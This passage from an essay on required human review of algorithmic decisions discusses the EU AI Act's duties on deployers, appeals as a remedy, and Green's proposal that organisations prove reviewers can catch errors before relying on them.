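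Defenders of required review can also point out that a law can keep responsibility with the organisation. The AI Act places its duties on the companies that supply high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. Organisations that use these systems must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. On this reading, an employer who assigned one exhausted person to check thousands of decisions a day could not use that person's signature as a defence. How well this works will depend on whether regulators look at reviewers' working conditions or only at the written procedure.

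Review may have value even when the reviewer catches few errors. A person refused a loan or stopped at a border may want someone who can hear an explanation and change the decision. That is a good reason to offer an appeal, which does not require a person to check every case beforehand. But an appeal can help only people who know that something has gone wrong, so it cannot help the unknowing victim of an impostor whom a border gate has let through.

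Green proposes that before an organisation relies on human oversight, it should have to provide evidence that people can do what the policy requires of them. Otherwise, it would have to justify using the algorithm without that protection. Providing this evidence would be hard for rare failures, because it takes so long to collect. But the requirement would make blame easier to assign fairly. An employer that measures a catch rate of 30% in tests knows that reviewers working normally will miss most of the machine's errors, so it cannot reasonably blame the reviewer for each miss.
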